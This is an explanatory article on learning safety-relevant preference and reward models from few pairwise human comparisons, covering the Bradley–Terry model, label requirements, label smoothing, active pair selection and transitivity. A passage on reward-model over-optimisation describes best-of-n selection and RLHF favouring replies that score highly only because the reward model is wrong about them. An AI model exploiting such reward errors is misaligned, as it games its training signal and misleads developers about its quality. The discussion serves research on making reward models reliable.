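# Learning preference models for safety from few pairwise human comparisons

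## What is a preference model, and how is it learned from comparisons?

A preference model is a statistical model that gives each item a score, so that the difference between two items' scores predicts which one a person would choose. The items can be chess players, photographs or, in most current work on artificial intelligence, replies that a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes to a user's request. The preference model learns from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two items and judges which is better, or safer, by a stated standard. One person's answer to a comparison is called a label. Once the model predicts labels well, developers can use it to score items that nobody has judged. A preference model is called a reward model when developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.

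In safety work, the stated standard is a safety-relevant property, meaning a quality that people judge and that bears on safety. Examples include how harmless a reply is, how appropriate it was to refuse a request, and how much risk a cyclist perceives in a street scene. No instrument measures these properties, and careful labels are slow and costly to collect. Researchers therefore try to build orderings they already know into the model, hoping to need fewer labels.

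In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving away. Three yes/no attributes describe much of what matters about the possible replies: whether the reply contains no threat, whether it offers a lawful alternative (such as mediation or a complaint to the landlord), and whether it softens its wording. These attributes combine into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles, which form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Three digits in that order represent each profile, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 110 is a reply with no threat, a lawful alternative and blunt wording. An annotator sees two replies and picks the safer one. Most people would presumably choose 110 over 010, which is the same reply with a threat in it. The effect of soft wording on safety is less clear, because it can make a refusal kinder but can also make a threat harder to recognise.

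### Why ask people to compare?

Annotators could instead rate each reply from 1 to 7, but comparing replies directly can be faster and more accurate. This is so even though a rating carries more information than a choice between two options, and two ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods in seven tasks on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people randomly assigned to score or compare. When people directly compared the areas of two circles, they erred 6% of the time, while comparisons derived from two numerical estimates were wrong 18% of the time. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% and 46%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, with a median of 144 seconds against 525 in a task about spelling mistakes.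 This is probably because people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads.

None of the seven tasks concerned safety, and five had a right answer, which harmlessness lacks. The other two, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of search results, are closer to safety judgements, but comparisons had only a small advantage on them: 29% disagreement against 31% for ratings on the taglines, and 22% against 27% on the search results. Later evidence on subjective judgements is more favourable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Agreement among the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the gap tended to be wider on the more subjective qualities. The study did not test safety judgements, but because the same experts judged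 the same paintings both ways, differences in judges or items can't explain the gap.

Comparisons and ratings differ in more than how noisy they are, though. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for chatbot replies and found that the ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Allowing annotators to answer "equal" inflates that figure, and most of the disagreements involved replies that people saw as close in quality. Still, the annotators seemed to use different criteria, giving higher ratings to denser replies but favouring accuracy when they compared. Switching from ratings to comparisons may therefore change which qualities a safety team measures, as well as how well it measures them.

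### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that suits the ranking of sports teams. Let s(a) and s(b) be the scores of two items. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

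The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If a scores 1.1 higher, its odds of winning are e^1.1, or about three to one, which is a 75% chance. A gap of 2.2 gives odds of about nine to one, or 90%.

This formula follows if every reply has a single true score, each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out these assumptions, which earlier work on chatbots had left implicit. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which is close to this one in practice. The assumption of a single score matters more, because it rules out cycles in which a usually beats b, b usually beats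 c and c usually beats a. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions and notes that real preferences violate it.

Learning means finding scores that make the observed labels probable. For a label in which item w won and item l lost, the loss is

−log σ(s(w) − s(l)).

The loss is close to zero when the model gave the human's choice a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for training reward models on pairwise data. Training lowers the loss in small steps, each changing the scores in the direction that reduces it fastest. If the model gave the human's choice probability p, one step adds η(1 − p) to the winner's score and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, where η is a step size the developer picks.

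In the letter example, suppose replies 110 and 010 both start with a score of 0, and set η to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The model gives each reply a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so when an annotator prefers 110, the scores move to +0.5 for 110 and −0.5 for 010. The gap of 1 now implies a 73% chance that 110 is preferred. If a second annotator agrees, each score moves by only 0.27, because the model already gave that label a high probability. If the second annotator instead prefers 010, the threatening letter, each score moves by 0.73 the other way, leaving 110 at −0.23 and 010 at +0.23. With smaller steps and many labels, the scores settle where the updates in each direction balance. If three in four annotators choose 110, this happens at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, where the model predicts 75%. If every annotator chooses 110, the updates never balance, and the gap keeps growing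 for as long as training continues.

Each step leaves the sum of the two scores unchanged. The data don't determine that sum, because adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the learned level of a reward is arbitrary for this reason, and Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero. The labels do constrain how far apart the scores lie, since doubling every score would turn a 75% prediction into a 90% one. But they do so only where comparisons link the items, directly or through intermediates. If nobody compared a threatening letter with a threat-free one, the labels would not determine the distance between those two groups.

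This matters for safety because a high score means only that a reply beats the alternatives people compared it with. A threatening letter can score high if people compared it only with seven worse ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single reward score has no probabilistic meaning, and that a developer who wants to block replies below some level of safety needs a further calibration step. Absolute ratings can provide that calibration. Zhao and colleagues ranked their paintings from comparisons, then mapped the ranking to a five-point scale using ratings of the few paintings on which the experts agreed closely.

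### From a language model to a reward model

Learning a separate score for each item is feasible with eight profiles but not with real replies, because almost every reply is new. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest among language models, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons by 2024, which was enough to rank each model from its own record. In reward modelling, a typical reply appears in one comparison, and the most important replies to score are ones that nobody has seen yet.

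Computing the score from a description of the item avoids this problem. For the letters, the score could be a weighted sum that adds 2.2 if the reply contains no threat, 1.1 if it offers a lawful alternative, and a small amount for soft wording. These three weights determine the predictions for all 28 pairs, and fitting them amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two descriptions. For free text, the description is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item. A language model already produces such a list when it reads a request and a reply, and normally uses it to predict the next word. To make a reward model, developers have the network output a single number instead, and train it on the labels with the loss above. Because all replies share the same parameters, training on a label for one reply also shifts the scores of similar replies.

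In one study of street scenes, the shared description improved accuracy much more where comparisons were scarce. For *Which cycling environment appears safer?*, Costa, Marques and colleagues (2024) showed 251 people pairs of photographs from Berlin and asked which place looked safer for cycling. They collected 7,281 answers, of which 18% were ties, and each photograph appeared in only 3.3 comparisons on average. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons held out from training in which the model scores the human-preferred item higher. Leaving ties out, a neural network that computed scores from the images reached 0.867, while Elo, the chess rating system, which uses only wins and losses, reached 0.591. On another dataset, with some two million comparisons of 1,900 computer-generated scenes, Elo and the network were almost equal, at 0.833 and 0.839. (The network's loss penalised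 wrongly ordered pairs by a fixed margin instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula, but the logic of shared scoring is the same.) Costa and colleagues also warn that perceived safety can differ from actual accident risk, which collecting more labels about perception will not fix.

The simplest way to apply the reward model is best-of-n selection, which Bansal and colleagues used. The language model writes n replies to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, instead uses the scores to change the language model itself. The language model writes a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and receives no reward until the final token, when it receives the reward model's score for the whole reply. A training algorithm, commonly PPO, then makes the choices that led to high scores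 more probable. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, often through the same Bradley–Terry formula, as *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes.

Researchers disagree about what the score measures. The standard account treats it as the amount of good that a reply delivers. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge decisions more than outcomes. If so, the score is better read as how far a reply falls short of the best available one. Both readings lead to the same code and the same choice when picking a single reply. The difference matters in longer conversations, where a developer would want to add up rewards across turns.

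### Why order can matter more than probability

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose the true scores of three letters are 0, 1.1 and 2.2, and a reward model gives them 0, 0.1 and 9. The model's predicted probabilities are badly off, but it still picks the letter with the highest true score. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a learned score r̂ is good enough for selection if it orders any two replies the same way as the true score r. Any strictly increasing transformation of r satisfies that condition. They call this goal order consistency and measure it by how often the model's ordering agrees with the annotators', which on held-out labels is pairwise accuracy.

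A model can agree with annotators and still be wrong, so Sun and colleagues offer a theorem that connects agreement with annotators to correctness. It assumes that annotators are right more often when the true gap is wide, and its conditions are strict. With both error parameters set to 0.05, the model must match 99.75% of the labels, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair. The theorem then guarantees the correct order on a little under 75% of pairs. Human labels on chatbot replies fall far short of these conditions. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. The theorem is therefore better read as a sanity check on the idea than as a guarantee about any real reward model.

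If only the order of replies matters, one can drop the Bradley–Terry structure and train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one reply alone, whether it won its comparison. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, using prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, and judged each reward model by the quality of the reply it picked out of 500. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifier's performance fell more slowly, and it became the better of the two. The labels came from existing reward models, with artificial errors that were rarer when the true gap between the two replies was larger. People also make errors that follow a pattern, such as favouring a polite tone, and the experiments did not test the effect of such errors.

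A correct ranking is not always enough. RLHF averages the reward over many replies, so the size of the gaps between rewards can affect which improvements training makes first, even when the ranking is perfect. A system that must decide whether to send any letter at all also needs a threshold, which a ranking doesn't provide. And pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, so misordering two nearly equal refusals lowers it as much as ranking a threat above a lawful alternative. For choosing among candidate replies, though, a developer mostly needs the order, so it is attractive to build some of that order in beforehand.

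### Two meanings of "built-in order"

An ordering constraint can apply to the items, in which case it is a ranking that the developer imposes in advance instead of learning it from labels. For instance, the developer may require 110 to score above 010 because the two letters differ only in the threat. The constraint limits which sets of scores the model can learn, whatever labels the annotators give.

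Monotonicity can also refer to how scores respond to new labels. Data monotonicity requires that adding a label in favour of a letter never lower that letter's learned score. The gradient step above always raises the winner's score when each letter has a separate score, but data monotonicity can fail when letters share parameters. Neither property implies the other. For example, a model might rank every threat-free letter above its threatening counterpart and still lower a letter's score after an annotator chooses it.

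## How many comparisons are needed, and which are worth asking for?

Ten letters form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but an annotator who never errs can rank them with far fewer than 45 answers. The letters have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and a yes/no answer can at best halve the number that remain. Finding the right one therefore takes log2(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, or at least 22 answers, and the best sorting procedures need no more than that. The difference widens for longer lists. A hundred letters form 4,950 pairs, but finding their order takes only about 525 bits. The annotator can skip the other pairs because all the answers have to fit one ranking, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a must beat c.

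Errors push the number back up. If an annotator picks the better letter only three times in four, each answer carries 1 + 0.75 log2 0.75 + 0.25 log2 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits, and ordering ten letters reliably takes at least 115 answers or so. That is more than the number of pairs, so annotators would have to answer some pairs several times. (Real annotators are more accurate on lopsided pairs than on close ones, so the true figure depends on how far apart the letters lie.)

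This arithmetic applies to a fixed list. For a reward model, which also has to score new replies, the number of labels needed depends mostly on how many features go into the score.

### How the need grows with the number of features

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d features. In the letter example d is 3, but for the embedding of a small language model it may be 2,048. Statisticians measure the error in weights estimated from n labels by averaging, over the compared pairs, the squared difference between the estimated and true gaps in score. In the worst case, this error is proportional to d/n even with the best method. Twice as many features therefore need twice as many labels for the same error, and 800 labels are far too few to determine 2,048 weights.

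The outlook improves if people care about only a few of the features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that when only k of the d weights differ from zero, the best achievable error is proportional to

k log(d/k) / n.

The factor k comes from estimating the weights that matter, and the logarithm comes from having to identify them. With d = 2,048 and k = 92, k log(d/k) is about 285, so reaching the same error would take roughly one-seventh as many labels. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so this is a rough guide at best.

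The method behind this rate must try every set of 92 features, which no computer can do. A practical substitute adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Its error is proportional to k log(d)/n, or about 700/n in the example, so the saving drops to a factor of three. This rate also requires that the features not be too correlated. Without that condition, Yao and colleagues can only guarantee an error proportional to the square root of k log(d)/n, and halving that error takes four times as many labels instead of twice as many. Embeddings may well fail the condition, since their numbers are often correlated.

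The value of 92 comes from an experiment with human labels on chatbot replies. Yao and colleagues trained only the last layer of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and the penalty improved pairwise accuracy by at least 3%. With 800 labels, about 4.5% of the 2,048 weights were nonzero, which is 92. With 3,200 labels, the share rose to 7.5%, or about 154. The count should not grow with more labels if people's judgements rest on a fixed set of features, but the experiment also weakened the penalty as labels increased, which lets more features in. The count is therefore a poor measurement of k. When Yao and colleagues trained the whole network, the gain shrank to 0.9%, perhaps because a network that can change its features already concentrates the relevant information in a few of them.

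The error is also an average over the pairs that annotators compared. This matters for safety work because a small average error does not guarantee a small error on kinds of pairs that are rare in the dataset.

### Why clear margins lower the need

A developer who only wants the best reply can tolerate errors in the scores, provided the best reply is well ahead of its rivals. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, turned this intuition into a theorem about regret, the true reward lost by taking the reply with the highest learned score instead of the truly best one. Their margin condition limits how often the best reply is nearly tied with a rival. Specifically, the share of requests on which its chance of winning is within t of 50% must be at most proportional to t^(α/(1−α)). The parameter α runs from 0, which amounts to no condition,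 towards 1, where the best reply is always clearly ahead. If E is the average squared error of the learned scores, regret is at most proportional to

E^(1/(3 − 2α)).

If E is 0.001 and we ignore constants, the bound on regret without a margin condition is the cube root of E, or 0.1. With α = 0.5 it is the square root, about 0.03, and as α approaches 1 it approaches 0.001. Easier decisions can therefore make the bound up to a hundred times tighter, even with the same labels and reward model.

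The effect on the number of labels is even larger. Luo and colleagues also bound the regret of a neural network when the true reward is assumed only to be smooth. For ten input features and a smoothness of 2 (roughly, a reward with a well-behaved second derivative), halving the main term of that bound takes about two million (2^21) times as many labels without a margin condition. With α = 0.5 the factor is about 16,000, and as α approaches 1 it approaches 128. No developer faces such numbers in practice, because the bound covers the worst possible smooth reward, whereas a reward model built on a language model starts with features that already capture a lot about the text. The ratio between the cases is more informative than the individual figures.

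Luo and colleagues tested the idea on simulated labels. They trained on 16,384 comparisons and made between 10% and 80% of them ambiguous by redrawing the win probability between 0.4 and 0.6. More ambiguity increased regret and made results vary more from run to run. They conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons.

This advice needs care with safety data. The margin condition describes the choices that the reward model will face, and deleting close pairs from the training set doesn't make those choices easier. If annotators split over whether refusing a request was right, that request is still borderline when a user sends it. Filtering makes sense for pairs that are ambiguous because the annotator was confused or rushed, but it also removes the only evidence about cases where the policy itself is hard to apply.

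### What happens to reward models when labels run short

A large neural network has far more parameters than a safety team has labels, and most pairs get only one label. A pair with one label looks unanimous, so training keeps lowering the loss by widening the gap between the pair's two scores, even when the label is wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports this pattern on pairs with strong preferences, where the training loss fell faster than on other pairs while the loss on held-out data rose. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most reward models have no regularisation (a training term that discourages extreme solutions) beyond the standard loss.

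The damage grows once developers optimise against the scores. Best-of-n selection and RLHF both search for replies that score highly, and among thousands of candidates some score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. This is called over-optimisation. In the classic experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and checked whether replies chosen with the small models also scored well on the gold model. Beyond some amount of optimisation, the replies no longer scored well on the gold model, and reward models trained on more comparisons performed better under optimisation. Gold reward models are now a common substitute for human annotators in research on label efficiency because they make thousands of labels affordable.

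In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots from comparisons of short movement clips. In a running task with 100 labels, two earlier methods predicted 25% and 32% more reward than the robot earned. Part of this error comes from the way reinforcement learning estimates future rewards, so the figures don't measure the reward model's error alone. In a walking task, every method tested improved as labels increased from 100 to 1,000.

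For chatbots, the number of comparisons needed depends on which kind of model they are used to train. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) took about 60,000 requests and chose which replies to compare. Language models trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 of the chosen pairs, using direct preference optimisation, did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs assembled at random. Reward models improved much more gradually, and needed 40,000 chosen pairs to match a reward model trained on the complete dataset without such selection. A language model may only need to learn a direction in which to improve, whereas a reward model has to rank all sorts of replies, including bad ones.

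### Getting more out of the labels already collected

One remedy is to stop the gaps from growing without limit. STAR, the method of Bai and colleagues, trains on slightly softened labels. Where a label records that w beat l, the training target becomes a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, as if a fraction ε of annotators had disagreed. The best gap for that pair is then finite:

s(w) − s(l) = ln((1 − ε) / ε).

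The gap settles at 4.6 with ε = 0.01 and at 2.2 with ε = 0.1. Bai and colleagues call this preference margin regularisation. It is mathematically the same as label smoothing, an older technique from image classification. STAR adds a second component that keeps the robot close to actions it has already tried.

In six online tasks, STAR reached 94% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, against 70% for the best earlier method. Softened labels account for part of the improvement. On the running task, an agent earned 492 points with neither component, 580 with softened labels alone, and 714 with both. The labels came from a script that compared the true rewards of the two clips without error, so softening helped by preventing overconfidence rather than by tolerating wrong labels.

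The evidence from human labels is weaker. Bai and colleagues report that STAR improved on state-of-the-art methods by 29.7% on previously recorded data with real human preferences. But in their results, the strongest earlier method was only about 4% behind STAR on the maze and locomotion tasks, and another earlier method did slightly better than STAR on four robot-arm tasks (79.3 against 77.0). All the experiments were in simulators, and none involved language.

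Softening distorts the scores when ε is too large. Bai and colleagues found that tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε and tasks with many labels with a smaller one, so a developer has to tune ε, which requires held-out labels. Softening also treats every label as equally doubtful. With ε = 0.1, the target gap between two scores is 2.2, whether the pair is a threat and a lawful alternative or two refusals that differ slightly in tone. This preserves the order of the responses but would make a threshold based on the size of the gaps less reliable.

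"Margin" also refers to a nearly opposite technique. For its Llama 2 chatbots, Meta changed the loss to −log σ(s(w) − s(l) − m), where m is larger when annotators expressed a stronger preference. This pushes the scores further apart on clear pairs, using information that a plain choice doesn't record. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, such margins helped only slightly when applied alone to pairs with strong preferences, since those pairs already differed widely, but worked particularly well when combined with softened labels.

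Another remedy is to create synthetic pairs. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) proposes LENS, which creates them as embeddings instead of text, so no language model has to write new replies. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding into a short code and reconstructs it. Small random changes to the codes yield new embeddings, and each new pair keeps the preference order of the original. The reward model trains on both the real and the synthetic pairs. The paper reports higher accuracy than methods that synthesise text.

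Whether LENS suits safety labels depends on whether replies with similar embeddings deserve the same label. If someone mislabelled the original pair, each synthetic copy repeats the mistake. A small change in wording can also reverse a safety judgement. For example, "I will tell the police" and "I will tell your husband" are similar sentences, but only one of them belongs in a lawful letter. If their embeddings are also similar, a synthetic point near the first can inherit a label that would be wrong for the second. LENS can smooth the scores between examples people have judged, but it has no information about kinds of reply that nobody has judged, so those require new human comparisons.

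### Choosing which pair to ask about

Active selection means using the current model to decide which comparison an annotator should answer next. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train on the labels collected so far, and keep several plausible versions of the reward model instead of one. They can be separately trained networks (an ensemble) or random draws from a probability distribution over the weights.
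2. For each candidate pair, calculate how much an answer would help to tell the versions apart.
3. Show the most informative pair, or a batch of such pairs, to an annotator.
4. Refit the model with the new labels and repeat until the budget runs out.

Methods differ in step 2. A common measure is expected information gain. Let p be a version's predicted probability that a beats b, and let H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) be its entropy, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The gain is the entropy of the versions' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

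Suppose two versions of the letter model both rate threats as less safe but differ on whether soft wording makes a threatening letter safer. For 110 against 010, both predict 90%, so the gain is zero. For two almost identical refusals, both predict 50%, so the gain is also zero, even though the outcome is as uncertain as possible. For a softly worded threat against a blunt one, one version predicts 90% and the other 10%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the developer should ask for this comparison.

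Keeping many versions of a neural network takes a lot of computing resources. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this burden by assuming that the useful variation in a network's weights lies along only 200 directions. Its method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over positions along those directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. Drawing a hundred plausible reward models from this distribution then takes little computation.

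Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead use methods from the statistics of experimental design. If x is the difference between the features of the two replies, and p is the predicted probability that one beats the other, the pair contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, picks the batch whose contributions sum to the matrix with the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the feature differences point in many directions, so the rule avoids batches of similar comparisons.

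With a single feature, the information is x²p(1 − p), which is largest when the gap in scores is about 2.4. The most informative question is therefore one where the model already gives one reply a 92% chance of winning, rather than a toss-up. A comparison reveals little about an attribute's weight if the replies barely differ in that attribute, or if they differ so much that the answer is predictable. Shen and colleagues accordingly recommend pairs with varied features and moderate differences in reward.

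A simpler approach comes from Swiss chess tournaments, where each round pairs players with similar running scores. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted it as Swiss InfoGain, which pairs the items whose predicted outcome is closest to even. In contrast, ActiveUltraFeedback's DeltaUCB rule picks the two replies whose scores could plausibly be furthest apart, given the uncertainty in both. A related rule, DRTS, gets a similar effect by random sampling.

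| Method | Compared with | Budget | Who gave the labels | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-optimal design | Six other selection rules | Rounds of 125 to 1,000 pairs | Existing reward models | Better rankings and better best-of-500 replies for the same number of labels |
| Swiss InfoGain | Bradley–Terry on random pairs | Under 2,500 pairs for 100 items | A formula with random errors and ties | Bradley–Terry needed over 17,500 pairs to overtake it |
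| ActiveUltraFeedback | Random pairs, fixed rules and three older uncertainty-based rules | Up to about 60,000 pairs | A language model acting as judge | One-sixth of the data or less for fine-tuning, about two-thirds for reward models |
| PreferenceEKF | Four other ways of estimating uncertainty | 60 pairs in each of 12 control tasks | Simulated from the true reward | Equal or better fit to held-out labels, about five times faster than an ensemble |

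None of these main results used human labels, which is the biggest reason for caution. The studies also vary in how closely they resemble the problem a safety team faces.

The most relevant result is for D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues tested with three language models on requests from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets. D-optimal selection did better than the other methods on both datasets and varied less between runs. Small batches with frequent refitting worked better than large ones and added little time, since refitting took minutes. Letting annotators compare replies to different requests also helped in most cases, though a person may find it harder to say whether a refusal about one topic is safer than an answer about another. The method depends on the embedding. If the features don't separate a veiled threat from a polite warning, selecting pairs based on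 those features can't target the difference.

The case for Swiss InfoGain is harder to judge. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos claim that it beat a complete round-robin of 4,950 pairs with a ninth as many comparisons, which implies about 550. In their second experiment, however, it needs up to 2,500 on average, and the claimed 86% saving over Bradley–Terry fits that larger figure. Even if the saving is real, it applies to 100 items with separate scores, each compared dozens of times. In reward modelling, a typical reply appears in only one comparison, so it has no running score that could be used to choose its next opponent. The method seems better suited to ranking a fixed set of models or policies than to training a reward model.

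ActiveUltraFeedback had the largest budget, and its headline saving of five-sixths applies to fine-tuning. For reward models the saving was about a third. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone was little better than choosing them at random. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, random pairs raised the score by 0.278 and uncertainty alone raised it by 0.297, a difference just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Two older rules, designed to find the best replies, did worse than random. DeltaUCB raised the score by 0.339, so favouring wide gaps did help. One possible reason is that judges make fewer mistakes on such pairs. The formulas for information gain don't account for this when they are based on the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model describes all errors.

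The same experiments included a way of making pairs that needs no labels. It takes one reply from a small model and one from a much larger model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. These pairs gave the best average result for fine-tuning but raised the reward-model score by only 0.100, far less than random pairs with labels. Counting labels also leaves out the computation needed to generate replies, because 30 language models answered every request so that the selection rule could choose two replies.

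PreferenceEKF worked with the smallest budget, 60 answers per task, and it kept its advantage even when it asked random questions. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning better from few labels, and choosing the questions added to it. Its reward models were tiny, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work at the scale of large language models. When they tested five methods on labels from crowdworkers, none predicted held-out answers well, which they attribute to annotators wanting different things. PreferenceEKF uses a bell-shaped distribution, which has a single peak, so it can learn one person's preferences but cannot represent two groups that rank the same items differently.

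## What does assuming a single ranking save?

Giving each reply a single score rules out cycles, which limits the answers a model can predict. Three replies allow 2³ = 8 patterns of answers to the three pairwise questions. Six of these match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or the reverse. With ten replies, the 45 pairs allow 2^45 patterns, or about 35 trillion, but only 3.6 million of those are rankings. Assuming a ranking therefore rules out all but about one pattern in ten million before anyone has answered a question.

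### Weak and strong versions of the assumption

Because annotators disagree, the assumption of a single ranking has to be about probabilities. Psychologists distinguish three versions of stochastic transitivity. Each applies when a beats b and b beats c at least half the time each, and they differ in how often a must then beat c. The last column gives an example where a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 80%.

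| Assumption | How often a must beat c | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the lower of the two rates | 70% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the higher of the two rates | 80% or more |
| Bradley–Terry model | Exactly as often as the sum of the two score gaps implies | 90% |

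The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of strong transitivity. Its score gaps add up, so the odds multiply. If A is preferred to B with odds of 7 to 3, and B to C with odds of 4 to 1, then A is preferred to C with odds of 28 to 3, or a probability of about 90%.

Strong transitivity also allows choices that no single score can explain. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and whose comfort declines in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 choices, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8. If each car had one score, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to be larger than the gap between cars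 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that car 1 would have to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8 choices, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it is so much more economical. The ranking of the cars is consistent, but the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the probabilities. Safety judgements could easily work like this, for instance if a threat decides the comparison and tone only matters between letters that are otherwise alike.

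### What the assumption saves in theory

Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately one can estimate all the win probabilities among n items from one comparison of each pair. They measured the worst-case squared error, averaged over pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best achievable error is proportional to 1/n. Under strong transitivity alone, it is at most proportional to log²(n)/n, so giving up the formula and keeping only the ordering increases the error by at most a factor proportional to log²(n). Under weak or moderate transitivity, the worst-case error doesn't shrink as n grows.

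If annotators compare only a fraction p of the pairs among n items, the error under strong transitivity is proportional to 1/(pn), up to logarithmic factors. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. Without transitivity, it grows in proportion to the number of pairs, because each pair needs its own labels. Going from 100 items to 1,000 therefore takes roughly ten times as many comparisons with strong transitivity and roughly a hundred times as many without transitivity.

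The method that achieves this rate is hard to compute because it searches through all n! orderings, and Shah and colleagues did not know of a fast method that matches it in every case. The fast method they analysed has an error proportional to 1/√n, which for 100 items is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Bradley–Terry scores are easy to compute, but they depend on the formula being right. In simulations where strong transitivity held but the formula did not, the closely related Thurstone model's error stopped falling even as data accumulated.

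These results are about preference probabilities. A developer who only needs the order of the items needs to assume only weak transitivity, provided annotators clearly favor one item in each pair. A ranking then exists, and sorting the items by asking annotators about each compared pair several times will find it.

The savings also depend on comparisons that link the items. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs determine the score differences that matter in the test. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons from UltraFeedback. The models trained on two datasets with a strong safety component, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, reached 74% and 75% accuracy, while one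 trained on UltraFeedback reached 82%. Both safety datasets had wide score margins but low connectivity to the test pairs. Learning to rank threats below refusals evidently does little to help a model rank two ordinary answers.

### Pairs that nobody had to compare

Suppose an annotator judging six replies prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e and e to f. If the preferences are transitive, these five answers determine the preferences for all 15 pairs, including ten the annotator never saw. In general, a ranking of K items determines K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

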